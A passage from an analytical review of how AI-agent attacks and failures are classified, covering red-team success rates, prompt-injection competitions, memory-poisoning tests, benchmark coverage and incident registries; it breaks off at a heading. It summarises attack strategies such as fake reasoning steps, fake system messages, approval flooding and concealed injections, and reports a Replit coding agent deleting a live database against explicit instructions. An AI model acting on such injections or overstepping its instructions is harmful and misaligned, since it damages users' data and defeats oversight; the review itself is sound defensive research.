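A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) announced version 2.0 and described the first version as "largely forward-looking". Twelve months of testing deployed agents had confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that the team hadn't expected. The announcement doesn't say which predictions were wrong. It adds seven categories:

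| New category | What happens | Grounds given in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | 336 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task change what the agent is working towards | The first version didn't separate an attack's method from its aim |
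| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent lies about its identity or permissions, and a coordinating agent believes it | Agents now delegate tasks to one another |
| Visual attack | Content on a screen carries instructions that people don't notice | Agents that operate screens are now in production |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps | Highly effective in red-team tests and hard to detect |
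| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools | 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025 |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or safeguards | Many of the most damaging red-team attacks depended on it |

Microsoft credits all seven to its year of operational data, but it mentions only session context contamination and capability disclosure in its summary of the test results. The others seem to come more from changes in the market or from clearer definitions. Some also overlap. For example, a tool description with hidden instructions fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse.

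The testers most often succeeded by getting around human approval. They flooded users with requests until the users stopped reading them, or split a harmful task into steps that were each too small to need review. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent. The taxonomy's first version had listed all three as existing failures, and none of its six novel security failures appears in the summary of results. The tests therefore support the familiar part of the taxonomy better than the predicted part, although the team may have tested few multi-agent systems. Microsoft describes the frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and doesn't say how many tests it ran.

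Microsoft's testers often had to learn how an agent worked before they could attack it, and sometimes this only took asking the agent about its capabilities. Only one of Brodt and colleagues' 36 promptware cases included Reconnaissance. Published demonstrations may omit this step because researchers tend to present the finished attack. But the promptware chain has no stage for research done before the injection, such as questioning the agent directly.

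### One attack with two success rates

Bryan and colleagues tested memory poisoning on an email assistant they built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it autonomously selected what to store in memory. In one email, the attacker asked it to remember to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. The testers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and needed a response.

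The assistant forwarded four of those ten. In the other six cases, it responded without checking its memory. The testers then changed the developer's instructions to tell the assistant to search its memory before responding, and the attack's success rate rose above 80%. The assistant continued to handle unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Ten emails are too few for a precise rate, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69% (95% Wilson interval). The reason the attacks failed is more informative than either measured rate, because a developer might well add the same instruction to make the assistant more useful and so make the attack more reliable. Each rate describes one assistant with one set of instructions, not memory poisoning or GPT-4o in general.

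### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a much larger test as a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, supported by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

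In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

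After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper calculates its success rate from all attempts, so an attack that a participant tried but never submitted counts as a failure.

The choice of measure makes a large difference, as the results for the models with the lowest and highest rates show:

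| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success (out of 37) | 35% | 100% |
| Proven attacks that worked when the researchers reran them | 2.5% | 45% |

For the last row, the researchers collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and tried them on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, but Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53%, replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most vulnerable. Even the ranking of models therefore depends partly on which attacks a benchmark contains.

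A low rate per attempt also offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and 0.5% is an average across 37 scenarios, in 24 of which Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives a similar warning, based on an earlier competition. On its benchmark of 4,700 selected attacks in 44 scenarios, most of the 19 models tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within about 10 to 100 queries.

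Dziemian and colleagues also built categories from the submissions. A language model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions, and a clustering program sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups. Another model condensed the groups, and the researchers then settled on 27 categories. The most successful strategy was to insert fake reasoning steps for the target model to adopt. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 4.0% for promising rewards or threatening punishments.

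These categories partly reflect the habits of individual participants. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, but all of them came from one participant. Without that person, the researchers might have missed the approach or judged it less important.

Most of the 27 strategies would probably fall under one ATLAS technique, prompt injection. The competition tested that part of the matrix thoroughly but covered few other columns. Participants could already see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so they had little to discover. Each attack also ended after one agent turn, so the results can't be used to judge whether injected instructions persist into later sessions, whether an attacker can update them, or whether they spread to other agents.

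### What a success rate can establish

ATLAS can label a technique "demonstrated" after a successful test, but the result holds only for the system tested, the time and attempts allowed, and the date of the test. The date matters because developers train new models against known attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks they had collected on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

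A low success rate doesn't refute a category. The model may resist the attack well, but the testers may also have lacked skill, time or the right wording. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If all 324 attempts on a scenario failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

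A high rate also doesn't show that criminals use a technique. Participants in the competition had information that a real attacker would usually have to discover. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That seems too strong, because an attack counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its final answer. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could therefore have succeeded almost twice as often as the headline rate.

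Success rates are better suited to comparing defences than to predicting what will happen outside the test. If the same people run the same attacks before and after a developer changes an agent, the difference between the two rates is useful evidence about the change's effect. The comparison still needs repeated runs, since some of the successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

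### Six benchmarks on one grid

Even a reliable success rate applies only to the attacks that a benchmark includes. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks examine how many of the known attacks public benchmarks cover. They began with 932 research papers from 2023 to mid-2026. A language model found 6,366 mentions of attacks in these papers, which the team merged into 2,521 distinct attacks. They had to merge mentions because researchers name attacks so inconsistently that one well-known attack appears under 29 names.

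The team then arranged the attacks in a taxonomy with 507 leaves, or lowest-level categories. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The team added the other 106 based on other security literature or reasoning about what an attacker could do. One of them covers instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, a route that Brodt and colleagues also describe. Adding such leaves makes sense because the collection of papers is incomplete. It included only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the taxonomy already had a place for the techniques in the other 18. But the additions also leave about a fifth of the taxonomy without support from the collected papers.

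For the audit, the team placed every leaf on a grid of four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, which correspond to four of the six STRIDE categories. Iyer and colleagues left out spoofing and repudiation because they think these don't apply to attacks on a running model. The columns group attacks by the kind of defence they get around. An attack counts as obfuscation, for example, if it disguises text to get past a filter, and as indirect injection if it exploits the agent's trust in outside data.

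The numbers below are leaves. The letters show where three benchmarks test: HarmBench (H), which tests whether attacks can make models produce harmful content, and InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A), which plant instructions in the data that agents read. An asterisk marks partial coverage.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
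|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment bypass | 78 H* | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H* | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three main benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) reach 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Without the two partly covered cells, the figure is 4 of 24, or 17%. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no new cells. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their table shows InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the others.

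The 106 added leaves don't affect the 25%, because that figure counts cells, and every cell with leaves has at least one from the papers. They would affect a count of leaves instead. The covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, or 81%, but without the added leaves the share could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%, depending on which cells the added leaves are in.

Counting cells and counting leaves can both mislead. Counting cells gives the single leaf for disrupting a service through obfuscation the same weight as the 125 leaves for bypassing safety training that way. Counting leaves makes a topic look important because researchers have written a lot about it. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells. Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage of cells covered, although they argue that it can only lower it. If they split the top row in two and HarmBench reached the same four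 columns in both halves, the benchmarks would cover 10 of 30 cells, or 33%.

The completely empty parts of the grid are stronger evidence than the percentage. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, although one published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks only for harmful answers would miss that attack, so its designers would also have to measure cost and delay.

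Some of the other gaps may come from how the taxonomy classifies attacks. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection has no leaves, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test such attacks, and EchoLeak seems to belong there. The taxonomy probably puts these attacks under system hijacking, because an agent often has to take an action to send data out. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks agreed fairly well on which cell each belonged in (kappa 0.84), but most of their disagreements over information disclosure and service disruption involved attacks on the boundary between cells.

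The audit is also a poor measure of how well benchmarks cover ATLAS or the promptware chain. Nearly three quarters of its leaves concern bypassing a model's safety training, and the grid does not divide attacks into stages. A benchmark could fill every cell without testing whether an attack lasts beyond one session or spreads to another agent.

### Sorting attacks by how the text works

One cell can also contain very different attacks. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attack's goal or how the text reaches the model. They combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them. Of these, 4,663 came from benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which participants attacked an email assistant protected by several defences.

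The scheme has six classes, divided into 34 techniques. An attack can belong to several classes at once:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of LLMail-Inject attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake system message | 35% | 76% |
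| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can recognise the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or the model's role in it | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

People who faced live defences disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers did. AgentDojo and InjecAgent share two cells of Iyer and colleagues' grid, but AgentDojo covers four of the six classes and InjecAgent covers two. An agent that scores well on either has resisted only some of the ways of writing an injection. But the last column shows what participants tried, and most attempts in such competitions fail, so it doesn't prove that disguise works.

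These classes can't substitute for the stages of an attack. In PIAtlas, the same sentence gets the same class in an email, a tool description or an agent's stored memory. ATLAS has separate techniques for poisoned tools and poisoned memory because it describes what the attacker does with the system. An attacker could also write a memory-poisoning instruction using any of the six classes. EchoLeak has four stages in the promptware chain but only two PIAtlas classes (instruction manipulation and social engineering), and neither number can be derived from the other. This follows from the definitions rather than from a measured comparison. In practice, a team that tests one wording at every stage, or every wording at one stage, has covered only part of the problem.

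Damianakis and Psounis tested their six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route. None required a seventh class. They also analysed 13 publicly disclosed incidents, none of which combined more than three classes.

This is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because the two researchers did the matching themselves and their rules make a misfit unlikely. Any injection that meets no other definition is classed as instruction manipulation, and anything that isn't about the construction of the text falls outside the scheme. They do say that a new class would need a new way of influencing the model, at least three independent sources and a defence of its own.

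They also checked whether a computer would group the attacks similarly without seeing the labels. It compared the texts by wording and structure and sorted them into 33 clusters. The clusters' agreement with the PIAtlas labels was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But attacks from different benchmarks with identical technique labels landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, so the clusters evidently also reflected each benchmark's writing style. A harder test would be whether people outside the project could consistently classify attacks published after the scheme without relying on the default class.

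## Incident collections as a test of the categories

Incident collections can test a framework's categories in two ways. An incident that fits no category may reveal a gap, and the number of incidents in each category can be used to check experts' judgements about which risks are most important. Both tests depend on who reported the incidents, why they reported them and how the incidents were later labelled.

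### The OWASP list against 6,639 incidents

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is a large test of this kind. It compares the experts' ranking of risks in OWASP's older Top 10, which covers applications built on language models, with public incident records. Lambros co-leads the project that produces the list, and Wilson founded and leads it. They call the analysis exploratory and unofficial, and it does not test OWASP's separate list for agents.

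They worked in five steps:

1. They collected 7,714 records. Most came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GHSA and OSV), and the rest came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI.
2. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read the records and assigned each to one of 20 categories or marked it out of scope. The 20 were the list's ten existing entries, six candidates for future editions and four narrower risks that count towards an existing entry. This produced 6,639 labelled records, 6,297 about software security and 342 about AI harms.
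3. One reviewer labelled 1,200 records to serve as an answer key. The reviewer judged each record from its text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision.
4. Lambros and Wilson used the answer key and 323 further checks to estimate how often the classifier was wrong, and corrected the count for each category.
5. They ranked the categories by corrected count and compared the result with a survey in which about 29 practitioners had scored the same risks.

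In simplified form, the correction is:

estimated incidents = labelled incidents × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of a category's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of its true incidents that the classifier found. Precision ranged from 93%, for prompt injection and supply chain risks, to 13%, for weaknesses in the databases that let a model search text by meaning. Of 100 incidents with that last label, about 13 belong there, and if the classifier had found only half of the true cases, the estimated number of true cases would be 100 × 0.13 ÷ 0.5 = 26. The full statistical model treats precision and recall as uncertain, so it gives each category a range of possible ranks, most of which span ten or more places.

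The two rankings agree only weakly. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the true agreement could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to moderate. The calculation leaves out three of the 20 categories because nearly all their incidents came from one type of source, so their recall could not be cross-checked.

### Why experts and incidents disagree

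Five categories account for the largest differences. The brackets show 90% intervals.

| Category | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

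Lambros and Wilson attribute the low incident rank of prompt injection to good defences. They argue that developers know the attack well and defend against it, so few successful exploits become public, while experts rank it first because so many systems are exposed to it. This may be part of the reason, but the method could produce a low rank even if defences were poor. Each incident gets only one category, and prompt injection is usually the first step in an attack that leads to another kind of harm. A classifier could reasonably file EchoLeak under sensitive information disclosure, which ranks near the top of both lists, and the incident would then not count as prompt injection. Prompt injection may also be under-recorded because it is a general weakness of language models, while vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products.

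Lambros and Wilson say memory poisoning has few records because the threat is new and public reporting hasn't caught up. At least two other explanations are possible. Attackers may not need it, since earlier research cited in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) found that they overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. Or attacks may be going unrecognised because the damage is delayed. The low count is consistent with all three explanations, but they call for different responses. If attackers prefer phishing, defending memory can wait, whereas undetected attacks would call for better monitoring now.

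Misinformation's high rank depends partly on how events that fit several categories are counted. A deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, but also weaponized abuse and a way of using images to get past safety filters. The classifier has to assign it to one category, so it adds to that category's count and is left out of the others.

Lambros and Wilson also attribute the count of 863 weaponized abuse incidents to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. But only 342 of the labelled records come from the AI-harm database, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from software vulnerability databases. Those databases rarely record deepfakes, so many of these incidents are probably miscategorized software flaws.

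### How far to trust the labels

Such errors probably occur because the classifier behind the ranking never used the "out of scope" option. About 38% of the records in the answer key belong to none of the 20 categories, but the classifier assigned each of them a category anyway. When the three models voted, they placed 2,394 records out of scope. Lambros and Wilson describe these as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools. But no more than 342 of them can come from the AI-harm database, so most must be vulnerability reports that mention AI but don't involve a language model.

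The answer key has weaknesses. The reviewer's initial label differed from the models' consensus in about 75% of the 1,200 cases, but the final label differed in only 553 (46%). The reviewer therefore adopted the models' answer after seeing it in roughly 350 cases. These changes may all have been correct, but they make the key less independent of the models. Nobody else labelled the same records, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Lambros and Wilson have published the initial labels, the models' votes and the final decisions, so someone else could repeat the exercise.

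The corrections are weakest for the AI-harm records. None of the 323 extra checks covered them, so the statistical model uses a starting precision of about 50% and, for 16 of the 20 categories, a recall of about 1%. Under the simple formula, each label in those 16 categories would count as about 50 incidents, so a few news stories could move a category far up the ranking.

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the experts' ranking is nevertheless "robust", because four other classifiers didn't improve on the original. The original scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy (which gives rare and common categories equal weight), and the others scored between 0.691 and 0.744. However, the experts voted without a classifier, so replacing the classifier can only test the ranking by incidents. Three of the four replacements were the models that had voted on the labels, and the fourth dates from 2024.

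They also tried their categories on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced 26% of that group's label assignments. They treat this as modest corroboration, but nearly three quarters of the labels didn't match. The set is small, and many of its incidents may involve behaviour that the older list wasn't designed to describe.

OWASP published the 2026 list in August. The blended ranking behind it gives the expert vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident data a weight of 0.25, after converting both to a common scale:

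final score = 0.75 × expert score + 0.25 × incident score

If a risk is one unit above average in the vote and one unit below average in the data, its final score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is still well above average. Prompt injection therefore stays at the top, alongside sensitive information disclosure, and misinformation comes seventh. Only the ten existing entries were eligible, so persistent memory poisoning isn't on the list even though the experts ranked it fourth. This edition does draw on thousands of real incidents, as OWASP announced, but the list is still mostly an expert ranking, so it can't be independent evidence that the experts were right.

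### The Agent Incident Registry

A collection limited to agents avoids many of the irrelevant records. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

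The registry distinguishes possible harm from "realized harm", which requires that a real party suffered a consequence. EchoLeak doesn't qualify because nobody documented harm to a customer. In a July 2025 case that does qualify, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

MITRE labels an ATLAS technique "realized" if attackers have used it in the real world, whether or not it caused harm. An attack that a company stopped could therefore count as realized in ATLAS but not in the registry. The Replit deletion is the reverse case, since it caused harm without an attacker.

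Kumar and colleagues base their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes, for example, cases involving driverless cars or people who acted on a chatbot's bad advice. Of these records, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. The table gives figures for the whole registry and for this main group. The main group's figures are sums of the paper's more detailed counts.

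| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Main group | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Vulnerability reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) | 336 | 81 (24%) |

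Whether a recorded event involves harm depends almost entirely on how it became public. Researchers usually report a vulnerability before it harms anyone, whereas an accidental deletion tends to become news because someone lost their data. The overall share of events involving harm therefore mainly reflects how many records of each type the registry contains. If researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations with the same results as the present 285, that share would fall from 38% to 24%, although no agent would have become safer.

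A few prolific sources also lower the share of records with realized harm. The largest is Embrace The Red, the blog of Johann Rehberger, who was also responsible for a third of the promptware cases that Brodt and colleagues coded. It supplies 75 of the 336 main records, none with realized harm. Without them the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues give a 95% interval of 20% to 29% for the original figure, which widens to between 15% and 38% when they group records by website. Even the wider interval applies only to this collection, not to agents in general.

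The same problem could distort comparisons between types of agent. Realized harm appears in 8% of the main records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the two groups also differ in their mix of disclosure routes. Attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary make up 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems and only 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that every group had the same mix, the shares with realized harm were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These records therefore don't show that autonomy increases risk, although it may.

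### Failures without an attacker

The registry contains 92 failures with no adversary, including destructive commands, unrequested posts and faults in vehicles or robots. In the main group, such failures account for 34 of the 81 records with realized harm, or 42%, though this isn't an estimate of how much harm accidents cause overall. An attack matrix has no natural place for these failures because its columns are an attacker's goals, so a company relying on one alone would overlook a well-documented kind of failure. OWASP's agentic list can accommodate them under tool misuse, cascading failures or rogue agents.

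Benchmarks that test only attacks also miss failures that occur without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, whose 1,054 cases combine 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks. Every case is an indirect prompt injection.

The registry also divides agent systems into twelve "attack surfaces", meaning the part of a system involved in the event. InjecAgent reaches three of them:

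| Surface | InjecAgent cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| Nine others, including memory stores, MCP servers and multi-agent systems | 0 | 0% |

The score of 3 out of 12 depends on some judgement. Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the kind of product that would use it. They didn't count the generic software that runs the tests, although it fits their "agent framework" surface and would have raised the score to 4 out of 12. One of the twelve surfaces is also just called "other". The absence of accidents is a firmer finding, because it follows from the benchmark's design and not from how anyone defines the surfaces. To fill that gap, testers would need to vary an agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without planting anything malicious, and check whether the agent causes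 damage.

### Why a full set of codes isn't validation

Kumar and colleagues also gave each of the 451 records within the scope of OWASP's agentic list at least one of its ten codes. They warn that such coverage "is not independent validation", although it appears to suggest that the list is complete.

The procedure was almost certain to give every record a code. It first excluded 36 records as out of scope, mostly perception and planning failures in systems that aren't generative AI, and then applied written rules designed to assign codes to the rest. The rules alone supplied the codes for 175 of the 451 records. Another 271 kept at least one code that a curator had chosen earlier, and five needed an explicit exception. Assigning codes at random would also have given every record a code, so full coverage doesn't show that the codes are accurate.

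The records have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one. Allowing several codes per record makes it easier to find a place for every incident but makes the counts per category hard to interpret. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, and no one has independently checked the codes that the rules added later.

A fairer test would fix the rules in advance, apply them to incidents published later and allow coders to answer "none of these". The registry's own classification of triggers has such an option. It sorts the ways an event can begin into eight families, and 113 of the 487 records (23%) ended up in "other". This result is more informative than a 100% fit because researchers can examine those records for a missing category.

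### Stage order and gaps in ATLAS

Incident collections could also provide evidence about the order of attack stages. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 case studies from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 threats from research papers. The most common tactic was ML Attack Staging (now AI Attack Staging), which occurred 30 times, followed by Impact with 21 and Resource Development with 15.

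The table shows the five sequences they report as most common, with the position of each tactic in the July 2026 ATLAS matrix.

| Sequence | Column numbers in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Attack Staging → Defense Evasion → Impact | 13, 8, 16 |
| Attack Staging → Exfiltration | 13, 15 |
| Attack Staging → Impact | 13, 16 |
| Reconnaissance → Resource Development → Model Access → Attack Staging → Impact | 1, 2, 4, 13, 16 |
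| Reconnaissance → Resource Development → Attack Staging → Defense Evasion | 1, 2, 13, 8 |

Two of the five sequences depart from the matrix's left-to-right order, because the attacker prepares a misleading input before using it to evade a model. This supports treating the columns as an unordered set of goals. But the sequences come largely from academic papers on deceiving or copying a model, where the preparation has to come first. They provide little evidence of how an attack on an agent unfolds over many steps. The data also end in 2024, before MITRE added most of its agent techniques.

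The coding is also doubtful in places. In four prompt injection cases, Foundjem and colleagues put the injection before the creation of the malicious input, which has to come first. For Tek Fog, an app reportedly used for political manipulation in India, they recorded the use of a pre-trained model, but in their own description they say only that the app "may" use one such as GPT-2. Their 12 incidents also include the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, through a flaw in its contract code rather than an attack on AI.

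Foundjem and colleagues also looked for threats missing from ATLAS and reported 26 attack scenarios that it didn't document, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from well-known research papers. These scenarios are new examples rather than new techniques. A keyword search of the database had returned 254 attacks, but they kept only the 18 that matched a tactic or technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, which left 12 after they removed duplicates. Many of the 236 discarded attacks were probably irrelevant, but any that needed a new technique would have been among them.

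The 26 scenarios could still be useful to MITRE as case studies. They also show that ATLAS's collection was incomplete, as one would expect when it relies on contributors.

### What incident reports leave out

An analyst can classify an incident only by what its report records. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Nearly every entry has a title, a date, a description and the names of the parties involved. The fields that would help test a framework, such as the attacker's intent or the cause of the failure, are optional and blank in most entries.

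The Agent Incident Registry has more technical fields, but the original sources often lack the information to fill them. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked. The field for the agent's level of access to its tools is "unknown" in all 487.

Pustozerova and colleagues set out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Two of them edited the paper, combining contributions from the other 23, who are academic and industry experts. The left column below summarises part of their proposal, and the right column gives inferences about how each kind of information would help someone place the attack in a matrix.

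| Information to record | What it would help an analyst decide |
|---|---|
| Everything in the model's context, and where it came from | Whether outside text redirected the agent or it went wrong by itself |
| What the agent read from and wrote to memory | Whether the attacker's instructions persisted, and when they arrived |
| The tools it actually used, as well as those it could have used | Which step moved data or changed a system |
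| The identity behind each tool call, and who delegated the task | Whether the attacker gained new permissions or used existing ones |
| How independently the agent acted at each step | Whether a person approved the harmful action |
| Messages between agents | Whether the attack spread from one agent to another |

Few incident reports come with anything like the transcripts that investigators had for the Hugging Face break-in. Following the list is also burdensome, because full logs take up storage and may contain personal data or trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how much an organisation should keep and how much of that it should disclose. Their proposal is expert opinion, and they haven't tested whether reports written this way would lead to better classification.

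Legal duties will fill only some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that they must include tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short to trace an attack that gradually corrupts an agent's memory. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this duty depends on harm, not on whether someone compromised the system, so it doesn't cover a flaw like EchoLeak.

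The incidents missing from a collection probably differ from the published ones, and stealthy attacks are especially likely to be missing. A compromised agent may alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that leaves nothing to report. Companies may also withhold incidents to protect their intellectual property.

The number of entries in a collection also depends on how much effort people put into it. Krawczyk and colleagues found 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project. Vulnerabilities in AI didn't stop appearing after 2023, so the drop must reflect what contributors submitted.

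### What a rate would require

The number of published incidents is the product of several quantities:

published incidents = agents in use × attacks per agent × share that succeed × share of successes that become public

Incident collections count only the cases that become public. Suppose a collection holds 10 cases of memory poisoning and 50 of deleted databases. If 2% of successful memory poisoning attacks and half of all database deletions become public, the actual totals are 500 and 100. Memory poisoning would then be five times as common, despite having a fifth as many records. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

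To turn counts into rates, researchers would need to know how many agents are in use and how much work they do. If reports of attacks double in a year while the number of agents quadruples, the reported attacks per agent have halved. Researchers would also need separate figures for different types of agent, such as those with and without memory.

Unreported attacks are harder to estimate. In some fields, researchers use the overlap between two independent lists:

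estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 60, and 30 appear on both, the estimate is 200. The method doesn't work for agent incidents because the lists aren't independent. Journalists, databases and security companies all pick up the same prominent cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate candidates, and they point out that these duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

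Incident collections also omit failed attacks, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an attack works. Ten successful injections would be alarming out of 20 attempts but encouraging out of a million. Companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked, so published incidents also make defences look worse than they are.

Aviation has had voluntary reporting for decades, but NASA, which runs the US system, still warns that its reports can't show how often a problem occurs. Aviation at least has separate records of the number of flights. The closest equivalent for agents would be hosting companies' logs, which could show how many tasks the agents ran and how many injections the filters stopped, but would leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

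## Studies of the people who apply the frameworks

Counts of incidents by category depend on how reliably people assign incidents to the categories. Researchers have measured how well people agree when they do this with ATT&CK, and others have run experiments on whether people who use STRIDE find the threats in a design. These studies covered ordinary computer systems, not AI agents. For agents, the MAESTRO and ASTRIDE papers offer demonstrations rather than experiments or measurements of agreement.

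### Agreement on ATT&CK techniques

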